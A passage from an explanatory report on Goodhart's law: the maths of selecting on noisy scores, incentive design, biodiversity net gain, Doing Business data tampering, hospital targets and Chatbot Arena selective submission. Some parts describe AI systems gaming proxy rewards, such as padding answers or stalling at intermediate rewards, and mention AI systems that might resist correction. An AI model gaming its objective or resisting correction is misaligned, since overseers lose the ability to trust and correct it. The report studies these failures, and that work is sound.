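Selection alone can cause the first two problems. Extreme values cause trouble either because people fitted a straight line to the middle of a curved relation or because different rules apply at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this failure at extreme values to extrapolating from data, and describes it as harder to anticipate than selection on noise because the change can be abrupt.

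A causal link can break even when everyone understands the system. A planner who builds windmills wherever the wind is strongest will slow the wind there. Likewise, the heart drugs described earlier suppressed the extra beats without removing the danger of death. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. In that case, padding an answer raises its score without improving it.

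Causal and adversarial failure differ in who acts. If a teacher uses marks to find out how much her pupils have learned, and then changes the marks, she deceives only herself. If a head teacher uses those marks to judge her, changing them is adversarial. Most gaming is adversarial, though the person doing it may rely on any of the other three mechanisms.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

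Selection on noise is simple enough to calculate. Let G be a candidate's true value on the goal, where higher is better, and let the metric M equal that value plus an error:

M = G + e

Suppose that G and e are independent, normally distributed and have means of zero. The best prediction of G from M is then a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since G and e are independent, Cov(G, G + e) is just Var(G), so

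expected G, given M = m: m × Var(G) ÷ Var(M), where Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(e)

If both variances are 1, the slope is one half, and a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The table shows the effect of choosing the highest scorer from larger and larger pools.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
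| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The metric, M, overstates the winner's true merit, G, by a factor of two. As the pool grows, this gap widens, but the winner's true merit also rises. With 1,000 candidates, choosing directly by G would yield a candidate with a merit of about 3.2. Choosing by M achieves 71 per cent of that gain, a proportion equal to the correlation between M and G.

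Manheim and Garrabrant say that selection on noise cannot be avoided with an inexact metric, but *Embedded Agency* describes it as seemingly the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here the correction is to halve every score, which does not change the winner. It can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others. If candidate A scores 4 with an error variance of 1, its expected value is 4 × 1 ÷ 2 = 2. If candidate B scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, its expected value is 3 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4, so B is the better choice. The correction requires an estimate of the error variance, which usually means comparing some candidates' scores with a criterion measure.

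The calculation assumes that the size of the error has nothing to do with the goal. A harm detector might instead miss most in the most harmful systems, so that bad candidates get the most flattering errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the normal case to allow for this. The slope becomes

(Var(G) + Cov(G, e)) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(e) + 2 × Cov(G, e))

With Var(G) = 1, Var(e) = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so a higher score means a worse candidate. This cannot happen if the goal varies more than the error, which is the condition they impose. The metric and the goal would have a correlation of about −0.35 among ordinary candidates, so a modest study with a criterion measure could reveal the problem before anyone set a target.

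### Why rare, large errors matter

Even a metric that does well in such a study can mislead people who select strongly for good scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether this happens depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose a candidate's true safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its score is its true safety plus an independent error. The next table compares three kinds of error, one per column. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.075, so the score always has a correlation of 0.97 with true safety. The figures are the average true safety of the top scorers.

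| Candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 1 in 16 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Top 1 in 87 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Top 1 in 1,200 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Top 1 in 75,000 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

The distribution of a proxy's error hardly matters when selection is no stricter than the top 1 in 16. Beyond that, stricter selection still helps a little if the error is normally distributed, doesn't help if it is exponential, and does harm if it follows a power law.

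True safety cannot exceed 1, so every candidate needs some luck in its error to pass a threshold above 1, and a safer candidate needs less. With an exponential error, each extra 0.075 of luck is about 2.7 times as rare, however much luck the candidate has already had. Raising the threshold therefore removes the same proportion of safe and unsafe candidates, and the mix of those that remain does not change.

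Under the power law in the table, an error twice as large is only 5.7 times as rare. To pass a threshold of 1.5, a perfectly safe candidate needs an error of at least 0.5 and a completely unsafe one needs at least 1.5, so the safe candidate is about 16 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 11, they need errors of at least 10 and 11, and the safe candidate is only 1.27 times as likely to pass. Passing then depends almost entirely on luck, and the average safety of the candidates that pass falls back towards 0.5, the average for a random choice.

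El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify such cases by the correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when that correlation approaches zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong when it becomes negative, so that further optimisation is harmful. But the goal can keep improving even as the correlation approaches zero. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the correlation is 0.71 among all candidates and only about 0.25 among the top 1 in 1,000, yet the top scorer from a larger pool is always better on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore define the regimes mainly by what happens to the goal as selection becomes ever stricter.

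| Regime | Expected value of the goal | An example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum, and the metric remains informative | Extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, although the metric becomes uninformative among top scorers | Goal and error are both normal, and the goal varies more |
| Weak | Remains below its maximum | The goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential |
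| Strong | Falls to its minimum | The worst candidates get the largest errors |

The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. The power-law column above is strong by the 2024 definition, because higher scores go with lower safety among the top scorers. It is weak by the 2025 definition, because average safety returns to 0.5 and does not fall to 0.

The expected goal can fall below its average only if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which candidates with the smallest true values get the largest errors, and strict selection then drives the expected goal to zero. Unexpectedly, lighter tails make the fall faster in their example, although heavier tails caused the harm when the error was independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal that has no lower limit. Their errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the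 goal, but their tails are heavier where the goal is worse. Selecting for the metric then makes the expected goal fall without limit.

These proofs show that disaster is possible but don't estimate how often it happens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for when to stop selecting more strictly. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49 per cent, and with 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent. This is much too cautious as general advice. With normal errors, there is no such stopping point. Even in the power-law column, where the rule would mean stopping at about the top 26 per cent, average safety continues to rise until about the top 6 per cent.

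Heavy tails could arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender that repeatedly shows a user an item, after which the user says whether the next one should be higher or lower on some scale. The user's answers drift towards whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose the recommender underestimates this drift, but across 100,000 versions its scores still correlate 0.8 with users' satisfaction. The version with the highest test score achieves a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version with the highest satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling, which is fair, since the whole result depends on one wrong assumption about habit.

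### Paying for a score

All these calculations assume that someone chooses among fixed candidates, but a target also changes what people do. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic model of this. In the model, an employer cannot see how a worker divides their effort between tasks, so pays according to measurements that depend on that effort.

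Suppose a company pays its safety team by a score. The team can fix harmful replies, with effort t₁, or disguise them so that the detector misses them, with effort t₂. Each unit of either kind adds one point, and the team's cost is half the sum of the squared efforts. If the company pays w₁ for each point from the first activity and w₂ for each point from the second, the team chooses its efforts to maximise

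w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ − ½(t₁² + t₂²)

A little more effort on the first activity brings in w₁ and costs t₁, so the team stops when t₁ = w₁, and likewise when t₂ = w₂. Weights of (1, 1) produce efforts of (1, 1) and a score of 2. But if a unit of fixing is worth 1 to users and a unit of disguise is worth −2, because it also hides problems from people who could have solved them, the true result is

1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1

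The company would have done better to pay nothing for the score. Weights of (1, 0) would be better still, but the company cannot set them. The detector's score does not show which points came from disguise, so the company can only choose a single rate, w, for every point.

Let h be the damage from a unit of disguise. The team's work is then worth w(1 − h), and its effort costs w². The difference is greatest when

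w = (1 − h) ÷ 2

If disguise wastes time but does no other harm (h = 0), the best rate is one half, compared with 1 if the team could not disguise anything. The best rate falls as h rises and reaches zero when a unit of disguise does as much damage as a unit of fixing does good. So a measure that people can game may still deserve some weight, but less than one they cannot game. This assumes that disguise and fixing are equally easy and raise the score equally well. If disguise were much harder than fixing, the best rate would be higher.

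The score in this example contains no random error. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that pay based on something other than the employer's objective will not generally produce the best effort, even if the worker does not mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two separate properties, risk and distortion. Risk is the uncertainty a measure brings to the worker's pay, and distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the objective.

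Holmstrom and Milgrom are mainly concerned with a different distortion, in which people neglect useful tasks that are hard to measure. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, and more on the basic skills tested.

Suppose a teacher willingly works 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, spending 20 on basic skills and 20 on everything else, and finds every hour equally tiring. If the school adds even a small bonus for basic skills, she can earn more by spending all 40 hours on them. A larger bonus might persuade her to work 45 hours, but she would still spend none of them on everything else. When the neglected work matters enough, a fixed wage is better than a bonus, even if the bonus is based on an accurate test. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the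 case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as the other activities competing for the same time become harder to measure.

This argument assumes that the tasks compete for attention and that people do some useful work without a bonus. If a teacher paid a fixed wage would do nothing, a bonus based on the narrow test might be better than no incentive.

*misaligned agents* (2026), a paper on managers' pay, argues that giving the badly measured task more weight makes matters worse, because strong rewards for a poor measure encourage gaming. The best contract puts more weight on what the employer can measure well, but the manager then gives those things too much attention. Designers of a harm index face the same conflict. If companies can easily manipulate the indicator for a harm, the weight that best expresses how much that harm matters may be too large to use as an incentive.

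### When the metric leaves something out

Most indices omit part of the construct they are meant to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes this from giving the wrong weights to a complete set of components. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens to the omitted part when an AI system optimises the rest without limit.

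In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which use a limited resource, but the system's objective includes only some of them. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to improve something in its objective. If the process settles down, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its minimum. This happens even though the objective doesn't penalise the omitted attributes, because they use the resource without improving the objective.

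One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being, which are hard to measure, out of the proxy. The paper assumes that both are high at first. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and that the system raises them equally at the expense of the other two.

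| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early optimisation raises true value because the neglected attributes were using more than their share of the resources. Past the second row, each further gain in the proxy lowers true value. The loss is especially large at the end, where a 0.1-point gain in the proxy lowers true value by almost 2 points.

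Here the loss is limited because no attribute falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss can grow without limit. Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh everything gained. The first condition typically holds when returns diminish, so that the hundredth unit of revenue is worth less than the first.

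Leaving an attribute out of the objective is not enough to make optimisation harmful. Suppose the true value is A + B, the two together cannot exceed 10, and the objective contains only A. Moving everything from B to A leaves the true value unchanged, because a unit of A is always worth exactly as much as a unit of B. The theorem also concerns a fixed objective that the system pursues to the end. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, the right objective for the others produces only improvement, but it is difficult to hold constant an attribute that nobody has listed. Small steps also help if the system wastes nothing and its objective contains the attributes that matter most at present, and people can revise the objective before taking more.

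The proxy may also include something that should not be there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a slight reward for an intermediate stage can stop a system from ever reaching the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 50 steps each time, an average of 2 points a step. If the proxy also gives 5 points, a twentieth of the real reward, for every step spent at a halfway stage, a system that maximises its average will stay there indefinitely. Similarly, an index that gave a chatbot a few points for each message about seeking help could favour endless conversations about therapy over a single useful referral.

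### Weights that reward real improvement

People who want a better score may find it easier to do the job better than to game the score, and the weights can influence which is easier. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when it is possible to make doing the job better the easier option.

Their example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour spent preparing to cheat on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour spent copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. For either mark taken separately, cheating is more efficient than studying. But suppose the test has a share w of the grade and points add up in proportion to the hours. An hour then adds

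studying: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2

cheating on the test: 3w

copying homework: 3(1 − w)

Studying is the best use of time whenever w is between one third and two thirds. With equal weights, it earns 2 points an hour and either form of cheating earns 1.5. If the teacher makes the test 80 per cent of the grade, cheating on it earns 2.4 points an hour, so the student stops studying even though neither mark has become easier to fake.

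If an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of a student's two marks, while an hour of cheating adds 5 points to one and an hour of copying adds 5 to the other, no weighting of the marks will get the student to study. The student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise both. Multiplying the marks or counting only the lower one would not help, because the student can improve both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher marks can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too.

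Real improvement therefore has an advantage when it raises several indicators at once and each trick raises only one. For a chatbot, fixing a dangerous reply might improve both the detector's score and what users say in interviews six months later, whereas rewording the reply improves only the score. The proof assumes that the evaluator knows how much each activity adds to each indicator. A regulator rarely knows this, and a developer may discover a trick that the regulator did not consider. The proof also assumes that people respond perfectly to the rule, but students, companies and landowners may not.

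### Must every target fail?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They say training never finds exactly the model that its objective calls for, because data, computing power and the model itself are limited, and the objective never captures everything the developers want. They therefore consider a gap between intention and behaviour practically certain, and think it unlikely that this gap meets the narrow conditions for a good outcome. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

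The first part of the argument is convincing, but a gap alone does not make optimisation harmful. In the normal example, the gap was large, with as much variance in the error as in the goal, yet the goal still improved at every level of selection. Showing that failure is the default would require evidence that the errors of real metrics have heavy tails or are largest for the worst candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their discussion of tails in deployed systems somewhat speculative.

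The theorems also describe what happens in the limit, but real optimisation stops before then. A company that picks the best of 16 designs faces little danger in any column of the earlier table, while one that searches through 75,000 may lose nearly everything it could have gained. Optimising a proxy can also help before it does harm. The recommender's true value rose before it fell, so a designer who stopped at the peak would have been right to use the proxy. Kleinberg and Raghavan's student learns more because of the target, as long as the weights are right.

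Maier and colleagues' claim about the breaking point is better supported. All three kinds of error in the earlier table gave a correlation of 0.97, so the correlation could not have distinguished them. Checking 100 random candidates against a criterion measure would probably not have helped either. Under the power law, there is about a 95 per cent chance that none of the 100 would have an error larger than 1, the kind that makes strict selection fail. Checking ten candidates from the top 1 in 1,200 would be far more informative, because their average true safety would be about 0.71 instead of 0.97. This check comes after some of the optimisation, so it is useful only where people can still reject what they have selected. Maier and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that might resist correction, and for those systems a check after training could come too late.

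## How do people respond when permission or money depends on a weighted metric?

Members of the running club can raise their fitness scores in three ways. Ben might report nine flights of stairs after climbing six. This is a *false input*, because the club applies its formula correctly but to a false figure. Ana might lie down before her pulse reading, as in the earlier example. The reading is accurate and no rule forbids resting, so this is *lawful exploitation* of the formula. Cleo might notice that stairs are the quickest indicator to improve and train on them all winter. She becomes fitter, though perhaps less than she would have by running, so this is *honest improvement* that the formula happens to favour.

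Submitting false inputs and lawfully exploiting the metric are both gaming, because neither makes anyone more fit to receive the permission or money. Checking the records can reveal false inputs but not lawful exploitation. Honest improvement is not gaming, though people may put their effort into whatever is easiest to improve.

### What developers promised in England

Six English councils required developers to use the biodiversity metric before it became compulsory. *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues, 2021) uses assessments submitted to these councils between January 2020 and February 2021. It covers 48 projects on about 1,000 hectares, and excludes projects with too little information, six that councils had refused and one unusual estate.

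These developers planned to reduce the area of non-urban habitat by 34 per cent while increasing biodiversity units by 20.5 per cent. If nearly all the units come from non-urban habitat, that habitat has to score about 83 per cent more per hectare than before (1.205 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.83). The metric allows developers to trade area for quality, so this involves no false inputs. The trade is an honest improvement if the better habitat appears and is worth what the formula assumes; otherwise it is lawful exploitation. Much of the lost area was farmland of low value to wildlife, but the metric's first designers had recommended that developers replace every lost hectare with at least one other.

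The developers planned to provide 95 per cent of the units on their own land, either within the development or next to it. The government had expected about 25 per cent to come from elsewhere. The plans for checking and enforcing the scheme, however, dealt mainly with habitat that developers buy from other landowners. On a developer's own site, councils relied on ordinary planning enforcement, which responds to known violations and has little money for routine visits, although the slowest habitats would not be due for 32 years. Official guidance encouraged councils to act only on "serious harm to a local public amenity", and a meadow with too few flowers would probably not meet that test.

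Developers can also gain from how their consultants describe the land before building. Two hectares of grassland in poor condition are worth 4 units if recorded as modified grassland but 8 if recorded as neutral grassland, which doubles what the developer owes. zu Ermgassen and colleagues gave seven grassland specialists the published survey information for 13 patches. The specialists agreed with the consultants' habitat type 42 per cent of the time, with the condition 64 per cent, and with both 31 per cent. The specialists also disagreed with one another, so these figures don't show that consultants favoured their clients. But a consultant can settle every doubtful case in the client's favour without writing anything plainly untrue. This falls between a false input and lawful exploitation, and the bias is hard to prove.

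A later study of the same councils, *Achieving biodiversity net gain by addressing governance gaps underpinning ecological compensation policies*, by Rampling, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, found cruder mistakes. In 21 per cent of the 152 projects it examined, the site's recorded area before building differed from its recorded area afterwards by at least 10 per cent. Councils had already approved about half of these projects. In some, 14.9 hectares were missing from the "before" column, which helps the developer, and in others 14.9 hectares were missing from the "after" column, which doesn't. The errors were probably careless, since deliberate cheating would have produced more of the first kind.

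### Did the promised habitat appear?

The metric gives credit for habitat that people have promised but not yet created. If nobody creates it, that input turns out to be false, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

Zu Ermgassen warned in *What the data is already telling us about biodiversity net gain* that all of the 95 per cent might be unenforceable. Rampling and colleagues later made a narrower estimate, that 27 per cent of all units were at high risk. They assumed that developers would create the right type of habitat on their own land but let it stay in poor condition, or leave existing habitat as it was. The developers in this sample had promised a 23.5 per cent gain, so losing all the units at risk would turn that gain into a loss of about 10 per cent (1.235 × 0.73 ≈ 0.90).

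For *Lost Nature* (2024), Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite visited 42 new housing estates in five council areas during the summer of 2024 to check whether developers had delivered the features that planning permission required.

| Feature | Required | Present | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Areas of scrub | 141 | 85.5 | 61% |
| Hedges | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Areas of wildflower grassland | 194 | 79 | 41% |
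| Bird boxes | 447 | 114 | 26% |
| Bat boxes | 421 | 107 | 25% |
| Invertebrate boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Features that were partly there or in poor health count as half. Overall, 53 per cent of the features were present, or 34 per cent excluding trees. Both figures are composite indices that count a single tree, a bat box and a whole meadow as one feature each. Trees make up about three quarters of the features behind the 53 per cent figure, and bird and bat boxes make up about half of those behind the 34 per cent figure. Counting only hedges, ponds, grassland, scrub and other planted areas, which are closer to what the biodiversity metric scores, gives about 47 per cent.

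Some of the missing habitat had never been created. Elsewhere, contractors had probably mown wildflower meadows into lawns, and the surveyors often could not tell which had happened. The campaign group Wild Justice commissioned the audit, which covered permissions that councils granted between 2012 and 2020, before the metric became compulsory. The audit is relevant because it measures whether developers kept similar promises under similar enforcement, but it does not test the present scheme.

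Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the scheme's procedures were working and most participants were optimistic, but too few developments were complete to judge the effect on nature. That effect may also be hard to judge later. The National Audit Office found that the government had no comprehensive record of habitat created on building sites and had given councils no extra money specifically for monitoring or enforcing it, according to Inside Housing's *Spending watchdog warns long-term success of ‘complex’ biodiversity laws are at risk* (2024).

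Buying habitat elsewhere doesn't remove the risk. *Biodiversity net loss at Belvedere* (Stein, 2026) reports that the waste company Cory paid £2 million to the Environment Bank, a firm that arranges replacement habitat, and that almost seven years later work had not started at four sites. This is a single case reported by a local news outlet, and the payment predates the compulsory scheme.

### Why a meadow earns more than a wood

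The formula's discounts for time and difficulty influence which habitats landowners create for sale. The table compares two options for a hectare of cereal field, using illustrative waiting times and difficulty multipliers.

| | Neutral grassland, good condition | Lowland deciduous woodland, moderate condition |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness × condition | 4 × 3 = 12 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Years to reach that condition | 10 | 30 |
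| Multiplier for time, at 3.5% a year | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Multiplier for difficulty | 1 | 0.33 |
| Units that count | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Change from a cereal field worth 2 units | **+6.4** | **−0.6** |

The two habitats would be worth the same without the discounts, but the discounts leave the landowner who plants the wood with fewer units than before and none to sell.

Miles, Duffus and colleagues did this calculation systematically in *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats*. They started with a hectare of either cropland or poor modified grassland, the two most common habitats on land that developers build on. For each, they calculated the change in units for 131 possible outcomes, covering 46 habitats in up to three conditions. Units fell in 54 of the 131 outcomes for cropland and in 45 for poor grassland. Without the discounts, 49 of those 54 outcomes and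 42 of those 45 would have gained units.

Changes to grassland or scrub produced gains more often than changes to woodland or wetland. The most distinctive habitats were less common among the gains than among the losses, because many of them are slow and difficult to create. Starting work five years before selling the units turned 55.5 per cent of the losses from cropland into gains, but grassland and scrub still produced gains more often. Miles and colleagues had no price data, so they could not calculate profits, and a scarce woodland unit might sell for more. However, their result is consistent with what landowners are offering, since neutral grassland makes up almost half the area promised in the market for habitat away from building sites.

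Turning a cereal field into a good meadow is a real improvement. So is replacing poor farmland under solar panels with better grassland, which earned some of the largest gains in Rampling's sample. But money could go overwhelmingly to improvements like these while wetlands and woods get little.

The same discounts protect valuable habitat that already exists. A developer who destroys a hectare of the woodland in the table has to provide 12 × 1.1 = 13.2 units, normally of the same habitat. At 1.4 units a hectare, that takes about 9.4 hectares of new woodland, even on land that initially scores nothing. Miles and colleagues conclude that the metric works well as a deterrent, noting that developers in the early-adopter councils built mainly on cropland and degraded pasture. The metric gives developers a strong incentive to choose that land, though they might have preferred it anyway.

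This makes the discounts awkward to correct. In *Delivering Biodiversity Net Gain in practice*, Tingley, Narbett and colleagues (2025) recommend lowering the yearly rate from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent. In the example, the new woodland would then count for 2.5 units, and planting it on the cereal field would produce a small gain. But a developer who destroyed a hectare of such woodland would need only about five hectares to replace it. Miles and colleagues suggest relaxing the difficulty multiplier only where the soil and other conditions suit the habitat, and using public money for habitats the market undersupplies. This would keep more of the deterrent, though somebody would have to check the conditions.

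### Gaining units without helping wildlife

Duffus and colleagues, whose study of ground invertebrates appears earlier, also noted an incentive to remove scrub and bare ground, which many invertebrates use for shelter, warmth or nesting. For most of the better types of grassland, Defra's checklist requires scrub to cover less than 5 per cent of the parcel and bare ground between 1 and 5 per cent. If a neutral grassland misses the top grade only because of its bramble patches, clearing them raises it from 8 to 12 units a hectare. This is lawful exploitation, because the surveyor's record would be accurate but the invertebrates could be worse off. The landowner may even believe that the clearance helps wildlife. The existence of the incentive doesn't show how many people have acted on it.

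Changes to a metric's formula also create opportunities for gaming. The blog post *Apples and pears* (Ashdown, 2026) describes a plan to compensate for lost habitat by creating eight areas of meadow in Bristol's parks. Four calculations with different versions of the metric gave gains ranging from under 1 per cent to nearly 61 per cent for the same eight sites. Natural England advised users to keep to one version throughout a project, but allowed a change if the client or the authority asked for one. Anyone free to choose the version could increase the calculated gain far more that way than by improving the meadows.

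Some developers avoid the metric altogether by claiming an exemption. The law exempts projects that affect less than 25 square metres of habitat and no priority habitat, as well as small groups of homes that people build or commission for themselves. Research reported in Inside Housing's *Three-quarters of developers claim exemptions from biodiversity rules* (2025) found that 75 per cent of applicants claimed an exemption, not counting householders altering their own homes. About three quarters of recent claims used the 25-square-metre rule.

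Many of these exemption claims are surely correct, since building on a car park destroys very little habitat. Others depend on a generous reading of the rule. Some developers counted only the ground under their buildings, although construction and later use would affect a wider area, according to Inside Housing's *Loopholes allow developers to ‘opt out’ of new biodiversity laws, experts warn* (2024). If the rule allows this, they are exploiting it lawfully; otherwise, they are supplying a false input. Conservation and business groups alleged "widespread misuse", but the share of applicants who claim an exemption doesn't show how many claims are wrong.

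### Altered data in the World Bank's Doing Business index

The best-known case of false inputs in a composite index involved the organisation that published it. From 2003 the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Local lawyers, accountants and other specialists described the rules that would apply to an imaginary standard company in the country's largest business city. Bank staff converted each answer to a score between 0 and 100:

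score = 100 × (worst value − country's value) ÷ (worst value − best value)

The World Bank's Doing Business index averaged the indicators within each of ten topics, then averaged the topics with equal weights. In the 2020 edition, the worst value for the time needed to start a company was 100 days and the best was half a day. A government that cut the time from 30 days to 10 gained about 20 points on that indicator. The indicator made up a quarter of its topic's score, and the topic made up a tenth of the overall score, so the country's overall score rose by 0.5 points. Many countries had similar overall scores, so a gain of 0.5 points could move a country up the ranking.

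Governments worked hard to climb the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. India rose from 142nd place in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Some of its reforms, including a new bankruptcy law, were substantial and count as honest improvements. But the Bank collected its Indian data only in Mumbai and Delhi, so officials could raise the score by concentrating on those two cities, which was lawful exploitation if businesses elsewhere saw no change. The index also relied on official rules, which were a weak guide to practice. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared its figures with the times that companies reported in surveys and found little relation between them (*How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, 2015).

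In August 2020 the Bank suspended the reports because of irregular changes to the data. In a review that December, it corrected the figures for four countries.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate how the changes had happened. The firm's September 2021 report concluded that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressured staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase. Staff first considered changing the method, for example by including data from Hong Kong, and then changed China's data on three topics. The investigators also found that, for the 2020 edition,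 staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it would replace Jordan as the most improved country.

Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her. The Fund's board reviewed them and decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role. The economist Joseph Stiglitz called the report a "hatchet job". These disputes were mainly about who was responsible and why, since the Bank's own earlier review had already found irregularities in the data.

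The Bank ended *Doing Business* the day it published WilmerHale's report, and released the first edition of its successor, *Business Ready*, in October 2024. The new index combines specialists' answers with surveys of companies, so it covers both the rules and what happens in practice. It scores regulations, public services and efficiency separately and gives no overall rank that a government could ask to have improved. The Bank also publishes the detailed data, so outsiders can recalculate the scores.

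### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 to 2005, the British government gave the trusts that run England's public hospitals and ambulance services a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended mainly on a few key targets, most of them for waiting times. Six of the twelve hospital trusts that received no stars in 2001 lost their chief executives. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* in 2006.

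One target limited patients' time in emergency departments to four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004. Some of the reported progress on waiting times was false. Ambulance crews were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. Other trusts exploited the definitions. The four-hour clock started when a patient entered the department, so some patients had to wait outside in ambulances.

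At Bristol Eye Hospital, staff met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The clinical director estimated that at least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result. Staff exploited the target lawfully, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this neglect of unmeasured work.

The four-hour target still seems to have saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye examined the many patients whose visits ended just before the limit. They used the pattern of visits further from the four-hour mark to estimate how long these patients would have stayed without the target. They estimated that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes on average and reduced their mortality by 14 per cent. Doctors also admitted more patients to hospital wards, perhaps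 in some cases only to meet the target. Gruber and colleagues found strongly suggestive evidence that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had saved lives. Their figures depend on how accurately they estimated waits without the target.

Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, and shorter waits also indicate good care, which may help to explain why trying to improve this number did so much good. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which did not enforce its targets in the same way. They found that England's targets had also reduced waits for planned treatment, without any apparent decline in other aspects of care. This finding is compatible with what happened in Bristol, because an average across many hospitals can hide serious harm in a few.

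## What happens when AI developers and AI systems are judged by a score?

An AI developer can respond to a score in all the ways a hospital manager or landowner can. It can also make dozens of versions of its product, have them scored, and publish only the best result.

### Choosing which model to submit

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into an Arena score that works like a chess rating. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model 100 points ahead of another should win 64 per cent of their contests, and one 10 points ahead should win 51 per cent.

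*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million contests and found that some developers had privately tested several versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard, and Meta had 27 shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

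An Arena score reflects luck as well as merit, because each model receives a limited number of votes. In one test, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

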